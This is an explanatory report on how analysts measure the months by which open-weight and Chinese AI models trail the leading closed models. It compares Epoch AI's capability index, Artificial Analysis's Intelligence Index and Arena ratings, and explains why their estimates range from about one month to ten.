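# How many months open-weight and Chinese AI models lag behind the leading closed models

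## What a lag in months means

A closed AI model runs on computers that its developer or a partner company controls, and customers use it through a chat page or a programming interface (an API). The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model does, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Since 2023 the most capable models have been closed ones from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Open-weight models, the best of them now mostly Chinese, have lagged behind, and research groups, government bodies and private analysts have tried to measure the lag in months. Their estimates for 2026 range from about one month to about ten.

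That spread comes partly from real uncertainty about the models and partly from people measuring different quantities and calling them all "the gap".

An open-weight model is not necessarily fully open source. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in its 2026 survey. None of them came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Licences also vary. The research organisation Epoch AI counts both OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4 31B as open-weight, but lists the first as unrestricted and the second as restricted in use. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips.

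A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The frontier on a benchmark is the best score that any model has reached up to a given date. It never falls, so a plot of it over time stays flat until a model beats the record, then steps up. One can also plot the frontier for closed models alone, or for open-weight models alone. The lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in score between the frontier and the best follower on the same day.

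### Open against closed, Chinese against American

The lag can refer to the best open-weight model or the best Chinese model, and press reports often treat these as the same thing. The two categories overlap heavily, but some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models come from other countries.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), Gemma 4 31B (Google), Ergo (Amazon) |
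| Chinese | Qwen3-Max, Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | R1, V4-Pro (DeepSeek), Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, but the company has not released the weights of its largest models. It offered Qwen3-Max in September 2025 only through its chat site and API, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. It did the same with Qwen4-Max in late 2026 and promised smaller versions later, The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reported.

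Some press reports have treated comparisons of open-weight and closed models as comparisons of China and the US. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented the result as a finding about the two countries. The Tom's Hardware headline did something similar with a Mozilla estimate about open and closed models. Neither is far wrong about the top models, because the leading open-weight models were Chinese. But these comparisons leave out closed Chinese models, which a claim about China's position would have to include.

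Epoch AI has measured both lags. It found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. It says this gap closely resembles the one between open and closed models, but in October 2025 it gave an average lag of only three months for open-weight models. It is hard to say how much of the difference is real. Meta's Llama models, which are American and open-weight, shortened the open-weight lag in the early years but not the Chinese one. The results also depend on the rule for calling two models equal. The Chinese–American comparison treats scores within one point as the same, while the 2026 edition of the open–closed comparison is more lenient and accepts a statistical tie.

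When the frontier is American and closed and the best open-weight model is Chinese, the Chinese lag cannot be longer than the open-weight lag, because Chinese models include that open-weight model and perhaps a better closed one. This was the situation at the end of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, 177 days behind. Alibaba says that its closed model Qwen4-Max beats Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding. If independent tests also showed it ahead on a broad measure, the Chinese lag would be shorter than the open-weight lag.

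### Reading a chart across and reading it down

In an invented example, closed developers set records of 50 points on 1 January, 60 on 1 May and 70 on 1 September. Open-weight developers reach 48 points on 1 April, 58 on 1 August and 68 on 1 December.

The vertical reading is the number of points between the two curves on a single day. The horizontal reading is the distance from the open-weight curve on that day left to the closed curve at the same height. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) defines the horizontal gap on a release day as D − T, where D is the open-weight model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least as high. For the model released on 1 April, D is 1 April and T is 1 January, so the lag is three months.

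| Date | Event | Best closed | Best open | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | open release | 50 | 48 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 May | closed release | 60 | 48 | 12 | 4 |
| 31 July | none | 60 | 48 | 12 | almost 7 |
| 1 August | open release | 60 | 58 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 September | closed release | 70 | 58 | 12 | 4 |
| 30 November | none | 70 | 58 | 12 | almost 7 |
| 1 December | open release | 70 | 68 | 2 | 3 |

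The lag in the last column grows by one day every day, whatever the closed developers do, and drops only when a better open-weight model appears. It repeatedly climbs from three months to seven, then drops back to three. The lag is therefore three months if measured only on the days of open-weight releases and five months if averaged over all days, and both figures are correct.

Real figures follow the same pattern. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, Raschka found it 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed. His other launch figures (71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 175 for Ergo) are also low points of the sawtooth, as are the figures in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which go down to 2.2 months. Epoch AI's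 figure of four months for 2026, by contrast, is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May. Release-day figures should be lower than a daily average even if everyone used the same benchmark and agreed on every score.

A closed release changes the gap in points but not the lag. If the closed model released on 1 September in the table had scored 90 instead of 70, the gap that day would have been 32 points, but the lag would still have been four months. The lag can therefore be short even when the best closed model has just moved far ahead. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used composite index, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* notes that the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

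The vertical reading shows such jumps, but the size of a point varies from one measure to another. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives Mozilla's figure of 3.3 in percentage points averaged over several benchmarks. On the index that Raschka used, the leading closed model scored 368 on 3 December and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31. Nobody can tell from 3.3 and 31 alone which gap is wider. The main appeal of measuring the lag in months is that a month is the same length whichever benchmark is used.

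In principle, dividing a gap in points by the frontier's annual gain converts it into a lag in time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score fitted from many benchmarks, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of eight points that Epoch AI found in early 2026 would equal about seven months. The horizontal average for the same period was four months, or six if an open-weight model had to beat the older closed model's score outright. The looser matching rule therefore seems to explain about two months of the three-month difference. The remaining month is unsurprising because the conversion assumes that both scores rise steadily, when they actually rise in steps. The conversion rate also changes over time. For models without long reasoning, Epoch AI gives a pace of only six points a year, which would make the same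 eight-point gap equal to 16 months.

The two readings can also give quite different impressions of the same event. In Mozilla's series, closed models led by 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 and by 0.5 in August 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 had brought the lead close to zero by February 2025. Raschka's horizontal figure for R1 at launch is 130 days. The underlying benchmarks differ, so the figures don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of the other.

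### Looking back and looking forward

A less obvious ambiguity is which date a lag belongs to, and R1 is also the standard example of this. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first models that work through a problem at length before answering. On 20 January 2025, 130 days or about 4.3 months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which reached a similar level on several benchmarks. Those 4.3 months could be reported as the lag in September 2024 or as the lag in January 2025.

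If the 4.3 months is filed under January, it is a backward-looking lag, which measures how far back one must go to find a closed frontier no better than January's best open-weight model. Dborin's *Prediction* defines the gap this way. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses similar wording, describing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as scoring where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. If the same 4.3 months is filed under September, it is a forward-looking lag, which measures how long open-weight developers needed to match September's best closed model.

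For a single pair of models, the choice changes only the position of a dot on a chart. Over a whole staircase, the two lags can differ on the same day. In the invented example, the best open-weight model on 1 August scores 58 points and is three months behind, looking back. But it is also the first open-weight model to pass the 50 points that closed developers reached on 1 January, so the forward-looking lag of the January model is seven months. The open-weight release of 1 April fell just short, at 48.

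Only the backward-looking lag can be known today, because both of its dates lie in the past. In October 2024, an observer could say that o1-preview had gone unmatched for a month, but its final lag of 4.3 months could not be calculated until R1 was released. Likewise, the forward-looking lag of today's leading closed models will be unknown until an open-weight model matches them.

It is tempting to estimate the forward-looking lag from the cases that are already complete. This gives an answer that is too low. Suppose that closed models pass ten new score levels in the course of a year, and that by 31 December open-weight models have matched four of them, after 3, 3, 4 and 5 months. The average is 3.75 months. Six levels are still unmatched, and one of these has been waiting for nine months. Its lag will come out at nine months or more, but the average leaves it out altogether. The quick catch-ups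 enter the data early and the slow ones are missing because they are slow. (Statisticians call such unfinished observations censored, and have methods that use the waiting time so far as a lower bound.)

The bias also gets worse towards the present, so it can create a false trend. If a closed model came out two months ago, any recorded catch-up to it took two months or less. A chart that dates completed catch-ups by the closed model's release will therefore show the lag shrinking towards zero at its right-hand edge, even if nothing has changed. Timeline charts such as the one in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* draw a line from the day a closed model first passes a score to the day an open-weight model does, so readers have to remember the lines that have no end point yet. Dating each catch-up by the open-weight model's release avoids the problem, because every catch-up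 on the chart was complete by the date at which it is plotted.

People care about the lag mainly because they read it as warning time. A developer can monitor a closed model, refuse some users or withdraw it, but permanently loses these options once the weights are public. The lag therefore seems to be the time available to prepare before anyone can download a given capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes this argument for defenders against cyberattacks. Preparation depends on how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed models, but the available estimates measure how long they took to match earlier ones. Using these estimates as warning time assumes that open-weight developers will keep catching up at about the same speed, and the actual lag could be shorter or longer. Even if the assumption holds, the warning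 time starts when a closed model first reaches the capability. If the lag is four months and closed models reached that level three months ago, about one month is left.

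## Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks

Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum and the test no longer separates them. A single benchmark therefore covers too short a period to measure a lag over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale that covers a longer period. Epoch AI has used it to publish four estimates of the lag, of three, four, six and seven months. Much of the disagreement among them comes from different rules for counting the lag.

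### From overlapping tests to one score

The index rests on a simple statistical model. Each AI model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope, and the slope sets how sharply scores climb once models approach that difficulty. Together the three numbers predict a score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Much weaker models score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%, so a benchmark distinguishes well only between models whose capability is near its difficulty. Psychologists use the same kind of statistical model, called item response theory, to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

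Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that have taken more than one test, rather than setting it by hand. GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems called OTIS Mock AIME and 19% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath looks much harder. Enough of these comparisons put all the benchmarks in order of difficulty.

They also make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 73%. Model C has not taken that benchmark, but on a hard one B scores 27% and C scores 50%. If both slopes are 1, the formula puts B one unit above A and C one unit above B, so C is two units above A. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 12% for A on the hard benchmark and about 88% for C on the easy one.

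The index covers 41 benchmarks and well over a hundred models. No set of model capabilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes fits all the known scores exactly, so a computer searches for the set that comes closest. Because the computer estimates all these values together, a new result for one model can slightly change another model's index score, even if nobody has retested that other model.

The fit produces scores in arbitrary units, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. A model halfway between the two in raw capability scores 140, and the scale has no maximum. A score means nothing by itself, but differences between scores roughly correspond to differences in the length of task a model can handle. When the index launched, five points corresponded to about a doubling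 of the "time horizon" estimated by the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. On that basis, a gap of eight points would mean that the leading closed model could handle tasks about three times as long.

The scores that go into the index come from Epoch AI's own test runs, from independent leaderboards and from developers' reports on their own models. Developers can pick the results that flatter them, and the independent runs are there partly to dilute this. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. All the settings of a model share a single score, so GPT-5.5 has the same ECI whether it thinks briefly or at length. The index also compresses everything into one dimension, and a model that is excellent at one thing may get a low score. (There are separate versions for mathematics,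 software engineering and cyber capability.)

Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper that describes the index's method, and some of the company's safety researchers helped write it. The index ranks Google DeepMind's models alongside others. Epoch AI says the index itself is an independent product to which it has full rights.

### Intervals, and the pace of the frontier

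A score based on four benchmark results is less certain than one based on thirty. Epoch AI estimates this uncertainty with the bootstrap. It draws randomly from the real results, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, then refits the whole index to the new sample. It repeats this many times, and the spread of a model's scores gives its uncertainty interval.

In the data behind the May 2026 estimate, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, with an interval from 155.8 to 167.5. The overlap is a misleading guide to whether the two models might be equal, because the whole scale seems to stretch and shrink between resamples, moving the leading models' scores up and down together. Even GPT-5 has an interval in this data, from 146.4 to 157.6, although its score is 150 by definition.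 In the edition of 1 September 2026, GPT-5 has no interval and Kimi K2.6's is much narrower, from 149.4 to 152.6. Finding out whether one model is ahead of another requires comparing the two within each resample, as the May method does.

Epoch AI also used the index to estimate how fast the frontier advances. It drew a straight line through the scores of the 13 reasoning models (models like o1-preview and R1) that held the record on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 (136.6) to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5). The line's slope, 14 points a year, is the pace used to convert gaps into months. A second line, through ten record-setting models without long reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gives a slower pace of six points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speed-up to April 2024, before the first reasoning models, and estimated that progress became 90% faster. The index scores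 are calculated without release dates, so the method does not build in the steady rise.

### How the May 2026 estimate works

The estimate of four months covers the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Epoch AI went through them one at a time:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those available on that day.
2. Compare it with each earlier record holder within every resample, and count how often the open-weight model comes out ahead.
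3. If it wins in at least 5% of the resamples, treat it as having plausibly caught up with that record holder.
4. Find the most recent date on which the frontier model was one that it had caught up with, and count the days since then.

The 148 daily figures average four months. The six-month version replaces the 5% test with a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher.

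Measuring the gap in points requires no such rule. The gap averages eight points, with a 90% interval from seven to 11. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a gain that took OpenAI eight and a half months. At 14 points a year, the average gap is seven months, with an interval from six months to more than nine.

The published scores are detailed enough to rebuild this average.

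| From | New record | Best closed | Best open | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | none | 154.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 7.7 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 | 154.2 | 148.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 148.2 | 7.7 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 148.2 | 8.4 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 148.2 | 9.5 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 | 157.7 | 151.6 | 6.1 |
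| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 151.6 | 7.8 |

The average gap, weighting each row by its number of days, is 8.2 points. The data lists no access type for Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which scored 149.9 on 7 April, and counting it as open-weight lowers the average to 8.1. The gap stayed between six and ten points throughout. Moonshot narrowed it twice, but American releases began to widen it again after nine days in February and after three days in April.

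The choice between four months and six deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the 5% rule strongly favors the open-weight model. A model that loses in 94 out of 100 resamples still counts as having caught up. The rule can also make a model with few results look closer to the leader than it is, because its score varies more between resamples and so beats a stronger model's by luck more often.

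Alibaba's Qwen3-Max shows how large this effect can be, though this estimate excludes it because it is a closed model. Its September 2026 score is 143.8, but its interval extends up to 157.8, so under the 5% rule it could plausibly count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored nine points higher. If Epoch AI collected more results for every model and nothing else changed, the four-month figure would probably rise towards six.

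The four-month figure is the age of the most recent frontier that is not clearly above the best open-weight model in the data. The six-month figure is the age of the frontier that the open-weight model has passed on the best available scores, which is closer to what most people mean by a lag.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the lag may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also includes only models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models. But the index can also miss a strong open-weight model that lacks results, which would make the lag look too long. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April, had no ECI score at the time. It later scored 149.2, less than Kimi K2.6, so leaving it out didn't change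 the estimate.

### One model, several lags

Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the frontier from about 150 to 153.45 on 18 November 2025. The two releases were 153 days apart, so by central scores Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 months behind on the day it came out.

Allowing ties would shorten this lag in jumps, so a small change in the estimated scores could halve it. Gemini 3 Pro is less than two points ahead of Kimi K2.6, so Kimi K2.6 may well beat it in 5% of resamples, which would count as a tie. In that case, the first model clearly ahead is GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, and the lag is 4.3 months. But GPT-5.2 Pro is less than one point above Gemini 3 Pro. If Kimi K2.6 ties with GPT-5.2 Pro as well, the next record holder is GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and the lag falls to 2.4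 months.

Another way to estimate the lag is to convert the gap in points to months, at 14 points a year. On 20 April the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.73, so the gap was 6.13 points, or 5.3 months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.35, and the gap grew to 7.75 points, or 6.6 months. The horizontal lag grew by three days over the same period.

Later results also changed the scores. In Epoch AI's 1 September data, Kimi K2.6 had fallen to 151.00, while GPT-5.4 Pro had risen to 158.55 and GPT-5.5 Pro to 161.71.

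| Kimi K2.6's lag in months | May scores | September scores |
|---|---|---|
| Since the first closed model with a higher score | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| From the gap in points just before GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| From the gap in points just after GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.6 | 9.2 |

The first row is unchanged because Gemini 3 Pro is still the first closed model above Kimi K2.6, so the gap between release dates is the same. This stability is a good argument for the horizontal reading, at least when neighboring scores on the staircase are far enough apart to keep their order. The other rows moved by as much as two and a half months, although the models did not change. With the September scores, the average gap from January to May is a little over nine points instead of eight. That is inside the published interval, but it suggests that the May edition somewhat understated the gap.

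The September data also extends beyond the period of the May estimate. On 15 July the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which scored 152.0 and was 7.9 months behind by central scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3, dated 16 July in the data, scored 157.3. The first closed model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, which puts Kimi K3 4.4 months behind. Its 5.2-point gap to Claude Fable 5, then the leader, also happens to convert to 4.4 months. Raschka's figure of 95 days, from another index, is more than a month shorter.

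### Why one estimate is three months and another seven

Epoch AI's two older estimates, three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese models, are harder to reconcile. The open-weight estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025. It was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the average gap on the index was seven points, with an interval from zero to 14. The Chinese estimate came later and used data up to December 2025. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2025 were Chinese, so if models from DeepSeek and Alibaba led both series, the two lags should have been close for much of the period.

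Nationality is part of the answer, because Meta's Llama models shortened only the open-weight lag. In the October estimate, Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so the open-weight lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini on 12 September. China's best models that July, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B, were almost five months behind under the one-point rule of the Chinese estimate. But the period of zero lag lasted only 51 days, so it cannot explain a difference of about four months in averages over more than two years.

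The difference in method matters more. The Chinese estimate, like the one of May 2026, is an average over days, while the October estimate is an average over score levels. The October estimate uses the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each ECI level, averaged over the whole range of levels that both groups had reached.

The two methods can give different answers for the same curves. In the earlier invented example, closed models set records of 50, 60 and 70 points on 1 January, 1 May and 1 September, and open-weight models set records of 48, 58 and 68 on 1 April, 1 August and 1 December. The average over days was five months. The average over levels can be worked out for the ten points between 50 and 60. Closed developers reached all ten on 1 May. Open-weight developers reached the first eight on 1 August, three months later, and the last two on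 1 December, seven months later. The average is therefore (8 × 3 + 2 × 7) / 10, or 3.8 months.

An average over levels is also subject to censoring, because it leaves out levels that no open-weight model has matched yet. In October 2025, the best open-weight model with a score was the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, at 139.6, while GPT-5 scored 150. The average therefore excluded the ten points in between. (This slightly overstated the unmatched range, because several newer open-weight models had too few results for a score.) Open-weight models turned out to be slow to reach those levels. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and no open-weight model passed it until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, more than nine months later. Reaching GPT-5's level took about eight months. An average over days counts such waits before they end. By mid-December 2025, the Chinese series already included the eight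 months since o3's release in which no Chinese model had passed it.

The wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 has a similar effect. It lasted 14 months from GPT-4's release, until May 2024. A daily average includes this wait on every day from the start of the series in mid-2023 until May 2024, with a lag that grows each day, while an average over levels counts it only in proportion to the points it covers.

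The one-point rule is also stricter than the October rule, which counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. The early scores were very uncertain. In the data behind the Chinese estimate, GPT-4's interval runs from 118.6 to 130.4.

The reported minimum lag of four months for Chinese models does not fit the estimate's written rule, which measures how long ago the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese one. R1 scored 139.3 when DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025. The leading American model had been o1-mini, with 136.4, until OpenAI released o1, with 142.3, on 17 December 2024. Under the rule, R1 should therefore have been just over one month behind.

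Four months is roughly the time from o1-mini's release to R1's. The calculation may have counted each lag from the day the matched American model came out, instead of the last day it led. If so, each lag includes the matched model's whole time at the top, which was three months for o1-mini. This would make the Chinese lag look longer than the written rule implies, and might account for a good part of the seven months.

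It is hard to say how much each of these differences contributes without rerunning the calculations, but the choice of method probably matters more than the difference between open-weight and Chinese models. Under the stricter rule, open-weight models trailed by six months in early 2026, close to the Chinese average of seven. Epoch AI also describes its four-month lag for 2026 as slightly larger than the October estimate of three months. But the 2026 figure is an average over days and the October figure an average over levels, so the one-month difference is weak evidence that open-weight models lost ground.

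## Public leaderboards: Artificial Analysis and Arena

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results, runs every test in its Intelligence Index itself, whereas Epoch AI's index relies partly on developers' own results. The company scored Kimi K3 within a day of the model's launch in July 2026. That score contributed to a public dispute over whether Chinese models had caught up. It implies a lag of 37 days, one of the shortest estimates of the year.

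### How the Intelligence Index is built

Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office workflows across simulated apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
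| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs done through a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific jobs done the same way | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual recall, with separate credit for not making things up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions on knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

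The total is a weighted average, so ten extra percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 raise it by one point, and ten on GDP.pdf raise it by half a point. All models get the same instructions, without worked examples. Artificial Analysis repeats five of the nine tests, running each three or five times, and averages the attempts.

Grading AA-Briefcase takes some judgment, because a business report has no single correct answer. Three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, share the work of comparing submissions in pairs. Artificial Analysis combines the results with pass-or-fail checks to produce a rating like those used in chess. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. Using three judges limits bias towards answers from a judge's own model family, but all three are closed American models, so a small bias against open-weight models is hard to rule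 out.

Unlike Epoch AI, the company also sets each test's weight by hand. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 objects to this in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In version 4.1, which was in use when Kimi K3 came out, 58% of the weight was on short coding problems and on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. scaling01 therefore regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general capability. That seems fair, although many people who ask about the lag want to know about everyday usefulness.

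### Scores from different versions

Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index in 2026. It drops tests that no longer separate the best models and adds harder ones, so scores tend to fall. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 in June, but 50 on version 4.3 in September. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5.0 with 59. That is one point below Claude Fable 5's June score, but it doesn't show that the frontier slipped, because the two scores come from different versions.

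No fixed correction can make scores from different versions comparable, because models' scores don't all change by the same amount. Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 42 on version 4.1 to 26 on version 4.3, and its gap to Fable 5 widened from 18 points to 24, although neither model had changed. Rankings can change too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3, but Google DeepMind lists them in a table at 57 and 49 on version 5.0.

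Even a minor update affects scores. In August, Artificial Analysis updated one test and replaced the AI models that grade answers on three other tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose by 2.7 points.

A lag calculated from this index is therefore only meaningful if every score comes from the same version. The June 2026 calculation in *How far behind is open-source AI?* meets this condition because it uses version 4.1 throughout. It covers 324 open-weight models, some from as far back as 2023, and measures the lag for the 23 that beat every earlier open-weight model. Each lag runs from the first closed model to reach the same score. The latest of the 23, GLM-5.2, scored 51, compared with the previous open-weight best of 44, and was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

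The shortest lag in the series is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The longest is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, which only matched Claude 3 Opus from that March. The early figures are less reliable because Version 4.1 is so hard that models from 2023 score near zero, where small chance differences determine their order. It ranks a small model called Solar Mini above Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, which were stronger, so Solar Mini has to be excluded from the calculation by hand.

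The choice of index matters more than any of these details. GLM-5.2 was about seven months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it was released, twice its lag on this index.

### Kimi K3 and the 37 days

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a score of 57 for Kimi K3, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 56. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 37 days before Kimi K3.

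This is correct under the June rule only if no other closed model reached 57 before Fable 5. In the ranking Artificial Analysis published on 16 June, also on version 4.1, Fable 5 led by four points, with Opus 4.8 second at 56 and GPT-5.5 third at 55. GPT-5.6 Sol came out later, in July. So the lag on release day was 37 days, or 1.2 months.

That figure depends heavily on Kimi K3's exact score.

| If Kimi K3 had scored | First closed model at that level | Released | Lag in days |
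|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | none | – | none |
| 57 to 60 | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 37 |
| 56 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 49 |
| 55 | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 84 |
| 51 | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 133 |

The lag would have more than doubled if the score had been two points lower, but a score three points higher would not have changed it. Muse Spark 1.2 gained more than two points from the August update. On version 4.1, a model could raise its total by one point by improving five percentage points on the most heavily weighted test.

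The lag also depends on which closed models are counted. Fable 5 was unavailable to customers in mid-June, and Artificial Analysis scored it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback for some answers. Without Fable 5, the first closed model to reach 57 is GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lag is one week. But excluding Fable 5 would be a poor way to measure capability, since the model existed whether or not customers could use it. The leaders in the June ranking also include GPT-5.5 but not GPT-5.5 Pro, the stronger version released on the same day. If GPT-5.5 Pro scored 57 or more, the lag would be 84 days.

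scaling01 tried several ways of matching Kimi K3 to the American frontier. Counting from the closed model just above it gives 1.22 months, and counting from the one just below gives 1.61. Drawing a line between those two models and reading off the date at which it passes Kimi K3's score gives 1.48. The fourth method fits a smooth curve to the American record holders and another to the Chinese ones, then measures the horizontal distance between the curves. It gives 2.89 months. Kimi K3 was unusually strong for its date, and the curve for Chinese models partly averages that away. The 2.89 months is therefore closer to a typical Chinese lag in mid-2026, and the 1.2 months is the lag of one very good release on its first day.

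Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind at release on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because that index places it below GPT-5.4 Pro, while Artificial Analysis places it above GPT-5.5. No rule for matching scores can reconcile the two indexes, because Kimi K3 had overtaken different American models on each.

### Arena's ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types any request, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. Arena fits a rating for each model so that the differences between ratings predict the votes as closely as possible. The scale comes from chess:

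expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a win rate of 50%, counting a tie as half a win. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI, uses these ratings to measure the open–closed gap and the US–China gap. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the formula to the report's figures.

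| Date | Comparison | Gap in points | Gap in percent | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | closed–open | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| August 2024 | closed–open | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | US–China | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | closed–open | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| March 2026 | US–China | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena with a score of 1,503. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5, scored 1,454, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The Chinese gap was smaller because China's top-rated model was a closed model. Stanford HAI describes the US–China gap as "effectively closed" and the open–closed gap as having "reopened", although the two gaps differ by only ten points.

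The report's highlights give the open–closed gap as 3.3% instead of 3.4%, apparently because the same 49 points is divided by the leader's rating there and by the follower's elsewhere. Mozilla's series has the same 0.5 and 3.3, so it probably shows this Arena gap rather than an average over several benchmarks, and it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### Why 3.4% is not a lag

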